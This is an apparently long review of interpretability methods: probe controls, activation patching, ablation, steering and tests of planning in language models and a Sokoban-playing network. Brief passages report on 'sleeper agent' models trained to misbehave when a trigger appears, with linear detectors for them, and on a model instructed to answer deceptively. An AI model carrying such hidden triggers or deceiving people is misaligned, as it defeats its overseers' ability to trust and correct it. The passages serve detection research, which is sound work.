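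Selectivity also distinguishes ELMo from the untrained network. A linear probe was almost equally accurate on ELMo's second layer and the untrained layers, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the former and 20.6 on the latter. Words were harder to recognize from the second layer, so the probe must have relied more on something else the layer had computed.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to how Hewitt and Liang built the control. It points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task. The best possible model for the control is therefore one that only memorizes, which makes the control a poor imitation of a language task. This is a good reason to give little weight to the exact selectivity of 26. The objection weakens the comparison between probes less, because all of them were tested on the same control.

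Random-label controls also need to test for the specific shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the answer when researchers copy them into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognizing the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

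The researchers scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. At the layers they focused on, all 50 probes scored higher than the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. Position alone therefore cannot explain the higher scores.

### Smaller probes

A probe with fewer adjustable weights can memorize less. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, the probe lost almost no accuracy and became far more selective. Training on fewer sentences also improved selectivity for parts of speech, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of arbitrary labels. Dropout, a popular technique that randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not reliably help.

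*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) addresses this concern by replacing accuracy with description length, which is roughly the number of bits needed to convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. The count includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so a complicated probe raises it. A probe that has to memorize the labels scores badly even if it gets them all right.

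Small probes can miss information that a network stores in a complicated form. When Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo for grammatical links between words, the simplest probe was 89.0% accurate and one with a hidden layer was 92.3% accurate. The larger probe may have found information in ELMo that the simplest one missed, or it may have learned more of the task during its own training. Its selectivity was slightly negative, meaning it was slightly more accurate on the control task than on the real one, so its higher accuracy could not show which explanation was right.

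### Test data that breaks the usual correlations

A probe that relies on the forest shortcut can pass all these controls if the baseline is crude. A small linear probe is enough to detect a forest, a trained network may represent the setting much more clearly than an untrained one, and the shortcut doesn't require the probe to memorize random labels.

Researchers can detect this shortcut by testing the probe on forest openings that the model continued with an animal other than a fox. If the probe still predicts "fox", it has been relying on the setting. Error trials provided the same check for the alternating rats, because they separated the memory of the last turn from the coming choice.

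Testing on a different dataset is easier but weaker. It rules out quirks of the first dataset, such as a stock phrase, but it misses shortcuts that work in both, such as the link between forests and foxes, which probably appears in many story collections.

### From the next few tokens to whole responses

Early work on future decoding in language models concerned only the next few tokens. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion parameters. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model produces "New" and then "York". The researchers copied one layer's activations at "in" into a run on an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model would still produce "York" after "New".

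A prompt optimized for this purpose recovered the model's later tokens with over 48% accuracy. A baseline that used only which tokens tend to follow one another reached 20.1%. This comparison was necessary because the second run also received the intervening token, and "York" often follows "New" anyway.

The baseline does not show how much a reader could have guessed from the whole passage. Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably favored predictable text. For the token after next, accuracy was 26% where the model was least confident about its next token and 95% where it was most confident. Much of the future text that could be decoded may therefore have been easy to predict.

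Dong and colleagues extended the approach from tokens to whole responses. They used probes to predict a response's length, the animal in a story, which option a model would choose after explaining its reasoning, and whether its answer would be correct. To guard against shortcuts, they balanced the classes so that a probe could not do well by guessing the most common one. They also tested larger probes and found that performance stopped improving before 128 hidden units. Probes trained on one set of prompts also worked on another, though often less well.

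But they compared these classifiers with random guessing, which anyone could beat by reading the prompt. A long arithmetic problem usually takes more steps to solve, and a model is more likely to get an obscure medical question wrong. A probe that detects a problem's length or difficulty can predict these outcomes even if the model hasn't planned anything.

Dong and colleagues reply in part that some attributes were hard to decode from the early layers and became clearer later, so the information did not come from the words alone. This is a fair point, but recognizing that a problem is difficult also takes processing, so the result does not by itself show planning. They also found that probes predicted response length far better than the models did when asked to estimate it, which they interpret as planning that the models cannot report. But the comparison is uneven because the probes had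 trained on many of the models' actual response lengths.

Dong and colleagues' results during writing are also ambiguous. The animal was easy to decode at the start of the response, harder in the middle and easier again just before it appeared. They suggest that models form an outline, then process mainly local wording and later return to the outline. If a plan guided the wording, one might expect it to stay decodable throughout, although the model could have stored it in a form the probe did not detect. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the decoded information influences the response. Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the animals and found little effect.

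*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) weakens the link between decodability and planning in another way. It reports that how far ahead models look depends on the task, and that their activations retain information about correct continuations that the models do not use. Researchers can therefore decode some continuations that the model never writes.

### Predicting the next events in a story

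Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, compared activations directly with the text. They gave four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters (OLMo, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral) the instruction "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. Another language model then marked the main events in these 2,000 stories, 23,355 in all, or about 12 per story. It labeled each event with one or more kinds of change:

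- Internal: a character's thoughts, feelings or motives change.
- Social: a relationship or social structure changes.
- World-state: the physical surroundings or someone's possessions change.

These labels make it possible to compare stories with different plots. To check the labels, three people judged 270 of the marked events from OLMo's stories, mixed with 138 other passages. At least two of the three accepted 91.9% of the marked events as main events, compared with 4.9% of the plainly descriptive passages and 28.6% of the passages with minor actions.

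At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the labels of the next event, the one after that, and so on. The researchers kept each story's events together when they split the data, so no probe was tested on a story it had trained on.

The probes were scored by average precision, which is higher when a probe ranks events with a given label above events without it. Suppose a probe ranks four events, and the first and third are social. Precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, so average precision is the mean of the two, 0.83. A probe that gave every event the same score would get 0.5, the proportion of events that are social.

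For the two text-only predictors, Jung and colleagues used a Gemini model to convert the story up to the same character into a list of 3,072 numbers, then trained the same kind of linear probe on these lists. One version converted the whole text at once, and the other averaged the lists for successive chunks. The activations counted as better predictors only if they significantly outperformed both.

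For the next event, the activations scored 0.754 in Gemma, 0.701 in OLMo, 0.656 in Mistral and 0.643 in Qwen, averaged over the three labels. Their lead changed with distance as follows:

| Events ahead | Lead over constant guess, range across models | Lead over better text predictor: OLMo | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.190 to 0.282 | 0.090 | 0.041 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 2 | 0.112 to 0.215 | 0.027 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
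| 3 | 0.091 to 0.181 | 0.027 | 0.008 | −0.014 | −0.014 |
| 4 | 0.075 to 0.160 | 0.026 | −0.017 | −0.022 | −0.019 |

Probes on the activations significantly beat both text predictors only for the next event. For later events, a linear probe on a summary of the text did about as well, and sometimes slightly better. Without these text controls, the researchers could have reported that all four models look at least four events ahead, because every lead over a constant guess in the table is statistically significant. Jung and colleagues suggest that unresolved conflicts and relationships make some kinds of later event more likely without determining which will occur. If two characters have quarreled, for instance, a reader can expect a social event at some point without knowing what the model will write.

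The lead for the next event is harder to explain away, because neighboring events were on average 344 characters apart and the probe was usually predicting more than the next few words. Still, the size of the lead depends on the text predictor. A summary of only the last three sentences did better than both main predictors for three of the models, and would cut OLMo's lead from 0.090 to 0.079. A stronger text predictor might cut it further. The kind of event that comes next is unusually easy to read from the models' activations. The models may be preparing that event, or they may represent the current situation better than a general-purpose summary does.

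### Steering with the probe's direction

Jung and colleagues also tried to change the stories by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a network's activations. They derived a direction v from the weights of the probe for social events and changed the activations x at one layer:

x ← x + αv

A positive α should produce more social events and a negative α fewer. The researchers applied the change at the end of the prompt and at every later token. They set its size in multiples of the activations' normal spread along v, measured at the end of each story's first event.

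In OLMo, with 100 stories per condition, steering worked in both directions only at the two highest strengths, 16 and 32 times the normal spread. At 16 times, the average share of social events rose by 17 percentage points when stories were steered toward them and fell by 24 when stories were steered away. Steering equally hard in a random direction lowered the share by about 7 points, so the effect depended on the direction and not only on disturbing the network. At 32 times, the changes were larger, but 7 of the 100 stories steered toward social events contained no events.

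Gemma did not respond this way in a pilot with 30 stories per condition. Weak steering had no clear effect. At eight times the normal spread, steering in either direction reduced social events and most of the stories degenerated. At higher strengths, none of the steered stories contained any events. Gemma had the highest average probe score of the four models, and its score on social events, the label used for steering, was close to OLMo's (0.673 against 0.679). The probe scores therefore did not predict that steering would work in OLMo and fail in Gemma.

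Steering failed in Gemma, but a different layer or method might have worked, so Gemma may still use the decoded information. In OLMo, where steering worked, the intervention lasted for the whole story, so it may have made every passage more concerned with relationships without affecting any preparation for the next event. Steering toward social events also reduced internal and world-state events. The push was 16 times the normal spread, far outside what the model usually produces, so the result is weak evidence about how OLMo writes without intervention.

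### Information that nothing reads

Sometimes it is enough to know that information is present. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Simple linear detectors distinguished triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%.

Showing that a network plans takes more evidence than these controls provide. A network writing a story could store a coming event in two places, while its later layers read only one of them. Both copies could be equally easy to decode, absent from an untrained network, and accurate even when the usual correlations break. A probe on the unread copy would then pass every control in this section. Erasing that copy would leave the story unchanged, whereas altering the other would change what the network writes.

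## How do patching, ablation and steering test what a network uses?

Researchers can find out which of two equally decodable copies a network uses by changing each one and seeing whether the output changes. Ablation, patching and steering all do this, but each replaces the original activation with something different, so they support different claims.

Let h be a network's activations at one layer and token position, and let d be a unit vector. The dot product d · h measures how far h points along d. The donor activations h′ come from the same layer and position when the network runs on a different input.

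| Intervention | Formula | Claim that a changed output supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h ← h − (d · h)d | The network needs something that lay along d |
| Patching | h ← h + (d · h′ − d · h)d | The natural difference between the two inputs along d, at this place and time, carries the effect |
| Steering | h ← h + αd | A push of strength α along d can influence the output |

Researchers can also ablate a whole component, or replace all of h with h′. Patching comes closest to testing causal use because it swaps one content for another, and researchers can predict from the new content what should happen. Ablation resembles silencing a rat's hippocampus, which can show that the rat needs the activity but not what the activity represents. Steering shows what a network can respond to, which may differ from what it normally responds to.

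### A variable that is easy to decode and does nothing

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network small enough to work through by hand. It turns a number x into three hidden units and adds them up with weights of 0, 2 and 1:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Suppose the input is 1, so the output is also 1, and the donor run has an input of 5. Intervening on one unit at a time gives these outputs:

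| Unit | Can a probe read x from it? | Patch from the donor | Ablate | Steer by +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Perfectly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | Not at all | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| h₃ | Perfectly | 5 | 0 | 2 |

A probe on h₁ always predicts x correctly, but changing h₁ never affects the output. Only h₃ passes x to the output. Steering h₂ has the largest effect, even though h₂ is otherwise always zero and so contains no information about x. A researcher who relied on steering alone would pick the wrong unit.

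### Decodability and effect in trained networks

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced a way to test whether a trained model needs the information a probe finds in it. They studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. They trained a linear classifier to read a grammatical property from BERT's final layer, then ablated the directions the classifier relied on. They repeated this with new classifiers until none did much better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT could still identify the words of a sentence. BERT was about 94% accurate before they removed anything, because it could see the words in this test.

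| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase far more accurately than guessing, which gives 59%, but removing that information did not hurt the network's performance. High probe accuracy therefore does not guarantee that the network uses the information. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing the information hurt performance, though six are too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general.

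The random directions are needed to interpret the first row because BERT's final layer has 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 of them leaves only 30. As another control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the missing labels and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the ablation of grammatical relations had removed other information too. The phrase result applies only to the final layer, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier. When the words were hidden, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by about one percentage point more than removing random directions.

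Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that activations in a vision transformer can carry decodable information without affecting the answer, and vice versa. A vision transformer divides an image into tiles and keeps activations for each tile and for a summary token, which it uses to produce its answer. They trained the network to count black shapes, then patched activations between an image with two shapes and the same image with one shape missing.

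In the middle layers, probes recovered the count only poorly from the tiles containing shapes. But when Huang and Chang copied the activations for the shape that both images shared into the one-shape image, its answer changed from 1 to 2. In the last layers, probes on these tiles were over 90% accurate, but patching the tiles did not change the answer. Probes could recover the count from the summary token by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only near the end.

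The network's design probably explains much of this. In the last layers, a count in the tiles has little or no way left to reach the summary token. In the middle layers, other tiles still send information to the summary token, which may overwrite a patched count. The patched tiles also carried only a rough count. In one test with a three-shape donor, copying a single shape's activations raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. Huang and Chang saw the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, but they tested only one small network, so their results show that such mismatches happen but not how common they are.

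A probe can also be partly right. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they had told to answer deceptively. They broke the model's activations down into 16,384 features and ablated 16 at a time:

| Features ablated | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
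|---|---|---|
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Aligned with the probe and ranked as influential on the answer | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Contributing most to the probe's score, given how active they are | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Ablating the features most aligned with the probe moved its score about three times as much as ablating those in the second row, but flipped half as many answers. The probe was still useful, since removing its whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. Ablating 16 features, chosen by taking account of how active each one was, had nearly the same effect. Almost all the flips were from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features therefore influence the answer, but ablating them did not make the model honest.

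Steering experiments also show that a direction can detect a concept well without controlling it well. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviors and found that how far apart a vector placed examples with and without a behavior did not predict how well it steered the model. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) identifies directions that detect a concept well but suppress it when researchers add them to the model's activations.

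### Activations that the network never produces

An intervention can put a network into a state that no input would cause, and the network's response may then reveal little about how it normally works. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three popular intervention methods produced such states.

Even patching from a natural donor can create unnatural activations if it copies only part of the donor's activations. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centered at (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

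Grant and colleagues also constructed a network in which this leads to a false conclusion. One of its units computes a + b − c − d from four activations and stays silent if the result is zero or less. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The unit is silent for all four. A researcher who wants to turn B into A might add the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B example gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which makes the unit fire with a strength of 0.5. The units that normally signal A stay silent, and the network outputs "A" only because of this unit, which plays no part in recognizing natural examples of A.

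Unnatural activations are harmless if later layers ignore what is unusual about them. Grant and colleagues suggest reporting how far an intervention departs from natural activations, and they trained patches to keep that distance small. In an artificial task, this training reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. They caution that a smaller distance lowers the risk of activating normally dormant hidden units but doesn't eliminate it.

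Steering is especially prone to this problem. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under realistic assumptions, steering in a random direction almost never produces activations that exactly match those from any prompt. But a steered activation could be very close to a natural one without matching it, so size is a more practical measure. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) found very large differences in size.

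One experiment gave models prompts containing ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. Some prompts had their answers shuffled so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Adding a steering vector built from the correct prompts at one layer largely restored performance on the shuffled ones. However, the vector was 77 times as large as the typical natural difference between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen, and 26 times as large in Llama. When scaled down to that natural size, it had little effect. Copying the activation from the correct prompt at that layer alone had less than 2% of the effect of copying activations at that layer and every later one. The large steering vector therefore restored performance without recreating the state the model normally reaches at that layer.

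One control is to patch in a natural donor activation at the same place, as Shih and colleagues did. Another is a dose curve, which measures the effect at a range of strengths, starting at the natural size. An effect that appears only at extreme strengths is weaker evidence about ordinary processing, and the output may also degrade at those strengths. *Why Steering Works* (2026) proposes that this happens because stronger steering carries activations further from their natural range. Researchers can also steer along the curve on which natural activations lie, instead of in a straight line. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that, on questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", this produced outputs that more closely resembled those of an undisturbed model.

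### A patch that wakes a dormant pathway

In the three-unit network, h₁ varies with the input but has no connection to the output, while h₂ is connected to the output but never varies. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along a direction halfway between them, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), appears to work perfectly. With an input of 1 and a donor input of 5, patching adds 2 to both units. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the donor input. The patch produces this output by using the variation in h₁ to change h₂, a pathway that the network never uses.

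Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a text that introduces Mary and John and stops at "John gave some milk to", the model adds "Mary". The researchers searched one layer's block of neurons for a direction carrying the order of the names. Patching along that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the entire block increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the next step of the computation, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

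In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about how networks spread information over many units. They also point out that the patch changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components can contribute to one answer, so one of them may matter without changing the answer by itself.

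Wu and colleagues object that h₃, the unit that does carry x, fails the same test. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the second part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test h₃ would count as an illusion too.

This calculation depends on leaving the second part at its short length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the formula for patching requires, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. But the dormant direction then passes too, because the output depends on only one direction and both contain some of it. With or without rescaling, the test can't distinguish h₃ from the dormant direction in this small network. Wu and colleagues are right that the test isn't a reliable definition of an illusion, but that doesn't account for the result in GPT-2, where patching the whole block had no such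 effect.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) use that comparison with the whole as a general control. In the small network, copying both h₁ and h₂ from the donor gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Since copying both units doesn't change the output, the effect of patching a direction within them must come from the intervention. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. Here, patching along (1/√2, −1/√2, 0) lowers the output by 4, which cancels the dormant direction's increase of 4.

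Tanyel and Ayvaz applied this control to distributed alignment search, a popular method that trains a direction to produce the intended output when patched. Across six small language models, patching the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, it changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these changes were small. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared, so much of the apparent effect came from rewarding the search for large effects.

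### Later layers that compensate

Ablation can also make a useful activation look useless. Suppose the small network's output were the larger of h₁ and h₃ instead of their weighted sum. For a positive input, ablating either unit alone would not change the output, but ablating both would reduce it to zero. A researcher who tested the units one at a time would conclude that the network needed neither.

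Like the rat with a fallback strategy, a trained network can compensate for an ablation, masking its effect. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which normally inactive components took over when researchers ablated others. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) suggests that compensation is more general, with successive layers pushing disturbed activations back toward natural ones. Researchers have better ways to deal with this problem in networks than in rats, because they can ablate several components together or probe the later layers to see whether the missing information has returned.

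Researchers may also need to patch several places together. Tanyel and Ayvaz used a movie review in which both an adjective and a verb expressed the writer's opinion. At an early layer, patching either word moved the model's output only about half as far as patching the whole layer, because the other word still expressed the original opinion. But if researchers keep patching more of the network, they eventually replace everything the output depends on, and then they get the donor's answer whatever the network represents.

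### Effects that any push would produce

Pushing a network's activations in some direction can change its behavior even if that direction has no special meaning, so the usual control is a push of the same size in a random direction. In the story experiment by Jung and colleagues, steering OLMo toward social events at eight times the normal spread had no significant effect compared with unsteered stories. It did have a significant effect compared with randomly steered stories, because random steering tended to make social events rarer. The experiment used only one random direction, and others might have had different effects.

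Random directions are also a fairly weak control. Shih and colleagues found that Llama responded selectively to the steering vector for its task, but Qwen also responded to several other structured directions of the same size. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses a stricter test. A direction for Paris should make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, a direction for Tokyo should do the reverse, and random directions should do neither. The paper also sets steering strength as a fraction of the activations' normal size, so that results can be compared across models.

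In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four language models toward or away from seven behaviors, such as flattery and refusing requests. Raj compared each steering vector with three controls: a random vector of equal length, a vector computed after shuffling the examples' labels, and a vector that disturbed unrelated outputs as much as the steering vector did. The steering vectors had much larger effects than any of the controls.

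Raj also checked unrelated abilities, choosing the steering strength on one set of questions and testing it on another. When accuracy could fall by at most one percentage point on each of three general tests, only 37.5% of the chosen settings stayed within the limit and still changed the behavior. With a three-point limit, 72.7% did. Some of the settings that passed still damaged abilities outside the three tests, so a check on unrelated behavior can reveal general damage but cannot rule it out. Tiwari and colleagues checked only whether the model still answered "True" or "False". All its answers did, which rules out gibberish but little else.

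### Steering that writes the answer

Even steering with a specific direction at moderate strength may only push the network toward certain words, without changing anything it uses in its computation. To test which is happening, Shih and colleagues trained language models to follow a series of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. Part of the state was a value of 0 or 1 that depended on the order of the moves. They changed the model's internal record of this value but left the written text unchanged.

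If the model computes from the record, its next value should be the one that the next move produces from the changed state. This happened 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for equivalent changes in random directions. When the researchers kept the changed record but swapped the next move, the model's next value tended to change accordingly, whereas a push toward a fixed answer would have produced the same value for any move.

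In the first version, a conventional steering vector produced the desired next value 64% of the time, so it seemed nearly as good judged by behavior alone. But only about 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that held the record. Shih and colleagues do not rule out that later layers converted the vector's effect into a change of state.

The same reasoning applies to a decoded plan. If researchers change the planned future and the network works toward the new one, the steps leading up to it should change too, and they should suit the new future even from a different starting point. An intervention that only inserts the answer could produce the new ending without those preparatory steps.

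## Do networks that play Sokoban and chess act on the future moves they encode?

Board games suit these tests because researchers know the rules. If they change a future move that a network encodes, they can work out which earlier moves would fit the new one and check whether the network makes them. Much of this research concerns two networks, one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and one that plays chess.

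### A network that plays better with time to compute

The Sokoban puzzles in these experiments have four boxes and four targets on a small grid. The player can push a box but not pull it, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable long before the player gets stuck.

*An investigation of model-free planning* introduced the Sokoban network, the DRC ("deep repeated ConvLSTM"). Each of its three layers keeps a set of activations for every square of the board and updates them mainly using information from that square and its neighbors. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and researchers call each run a tick. It carries the activations over to the next move.

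The DRC learned by trial and error, with rewards for putting boxes on targets and a small penalty for every step. It had no built-in model of the rules and no built-in procedure for searching through moves. It still solved 99% of the standard test puzzles, compared with 84% for a network designed to simulate future moves.

To test whether the DRC benefits from more computation, researchers made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a puzzle while the network kept processing the unchanged board. The agent then solved about 5% more of a harder set of puzzles. A simpler recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve.

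The extra time might let the network work out a route or just analyze the current board more thoroughly. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) looked at how the agent's moves changed on puzzles that it solved only with six extra thinking steps. Without those steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early, which could block the way for the other boxes.

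The Sokoban agent also often walked in a circle near the start without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Forcing it to wait for six steps eliminated about 75% of these early circles. In another test, researchers stopped the agent just before it circled and made it wait for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of puzzles, it then made the same moves for at least 30 steps as it had originally made after circling. Circling therefore seems to give the network time to compute.

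This complicates the extra-computation test, because an agent that already gives itself time gains less from being made to wait. Late in training, the benefit of waiting slowly shrank on the medium-difficulty puzzles. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network had become better at judging when it needed time. A small benefit from waiting is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't plan.

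### Decoding routes from the Sokoban network

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC and gave every square two labels based on what the agent went on to do. The first is the direction in which the agent next pushed a box off the square, and the second is the direction from which it next stepped onto the square. Each label is up, down, left, right or never.

These probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw board, and a second comparison helps explain why. When the researchers also gave the probes the eight neighboring squares, the extra input barely helped those trained on activations but considerably helped those trained on the raw board. The contents of a single square reveal little about whether a box will cross it, so the network must have gathered information from elsewhere on the board and stored the result at that square.

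Next, they made the agent wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 puzzles, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and decoded its activations after each tick. The decoded routes matched the agent's later moves better and better, even though the board had not changed. This improvement is good evidence that the network kept computing, but it does not show what the network computed. A fixed habit would not need the extra time, though an analysis of the board that becomes more detailed with each tick might.

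The routes can reach far ahead. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, a probe predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happened. Bush and colleagues also found that their probes became more accurate over the first 50 million steps of training, as the agent began to benefit from waiting. This is weaker evidence of a connection, because a network gets better at many things early in training.

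### Steering the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent follows the decoded routes by building puzzles that offered a short and a long path. The agent used these paths to reach the boxes in 200 puzzles and to push one box to a target in another 200. Without intervention, it took the short path.

The researchers then added directions from the probes to the network's activations. On squares along the short path, they added the direction for "never". At the start of the long path, they added the direction that would lead the agent or the box along it. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long path. As a control, they repeated this with random directions of similar size. The success rates, in percent, were as follows:

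| Layer | Agent's path: probe directions | Agent's path: random directions | Box's path: probe directions | Box's path: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random directions succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely. For the agent's path, the standard deviations were between 33 and 38 percentage points, so some random directions must have made the agent take the long way in many puzzles and others in hardly any. The probe directions still did much better for the agent's path in every layer and for the box's path in the third layer. Their advantage for the box's path in the first layer is less certain.

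Avoiding the short path is roughly what an agent should do if it uses the marks to choose its route, even if marking every step "never" works like a barrier that any competent agent would go around. The researchers also wrote a direction at only one point on the long path, so the network had to supply the rest. In the examples they show, the probes then decoded a new, connected route along the long path. An intervention that merely forced the next move would not produce this.

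The puzzles were simple, however, and each set of 200 came from only 25 hand-made layouts, which the researchers mirrored and rotated. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on thousands of positions from the most difficult standard puzzles. They tried to change the direction of the next move with a more precise intervention:

| Probe | Prediction score (F1) | Interventions that worked | Positions where at least one alternative direction worked |
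|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The last column is a fairer test of the hypothesis because many of the alternative pushes would have made the puzzle unsolvable, and the agent tended to avoid those. When the researchers stopped steering the network toward a poor plan, it usually formed a better one. The network evidently keeps recomputing its route from the board instead of just carrying out a stored plan.

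The agent probe's weak effect seems to conflict with the success rates above 90% that Bush and colleagues obtained for the agent's path. Later work by Taufeeque's group may explain the difference. It suggests that the network's record of the agent's path matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box. In Bush and colleagues' puzzles, the agent had to walk to the boxes first, so that record would have mattered.

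### Does the Sokoban network evaluate its routes?

Bush and colleagues' definition of planning also requires an agent to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. Their evidence that the network does this was mostly qualitative. In one puzzle, the decoded plan was first to push a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent from reaching another box. A few ticks later, the plan had changed to a longer route. In other puzzles, the network initially planned to push two boxes to the same target, then reassigned one of them. When the researchers blocked a planned route with a wall partway through a puzzle, the network found another route.

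Bush and colleagues chose these striking examples from puzzles they had designed to make the plans easy to see. They didn't measure how often the network corrected a bad plan or identify what triggered the correction. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

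The same group revised this account after examining the network's weights. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the routes without a probe. The DRC has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and 59 of them store routes. For example, a high value for a square in a "box right" channel means that if a box is on that square, the agent will push it right.

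The weights between these channels build the routes. Suppose a box stands in column 1 of an empty row and its target is in column 5. The box needs a push to the right from columns 1, 2, 3 and 4. In simplified form, the network proceeds as follows:

1. It activates "box right" at column 1, where the box is, and at column 4, next to the target.
2. One set of weights copies the activation at column 1 to column 2, because a box pushed right from column 1 ends up there.
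3. Another set copies the activation at column 4 back to column 3, because a box pushed right into column 4 must come from there.
4. The two pieces now meet and form a complete route.

These weights encode where a box goes when the agent pushes it. That is part of a transition model, which predicts the state that follows each action. Nobody gave the network this model, so it must have learned it from rewards alone. Weaker weights carry routes around corners, so the network tries to continue straight before it turns.

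The same weights can also erase a route. When a route runs into a wall, the network puts a negative value at the wall, and the weights carry this value back along the route until another option can take over. When the researchers replaced the negative values at a wall with positive ones in one large puzzle, the network kept the route through the wall.

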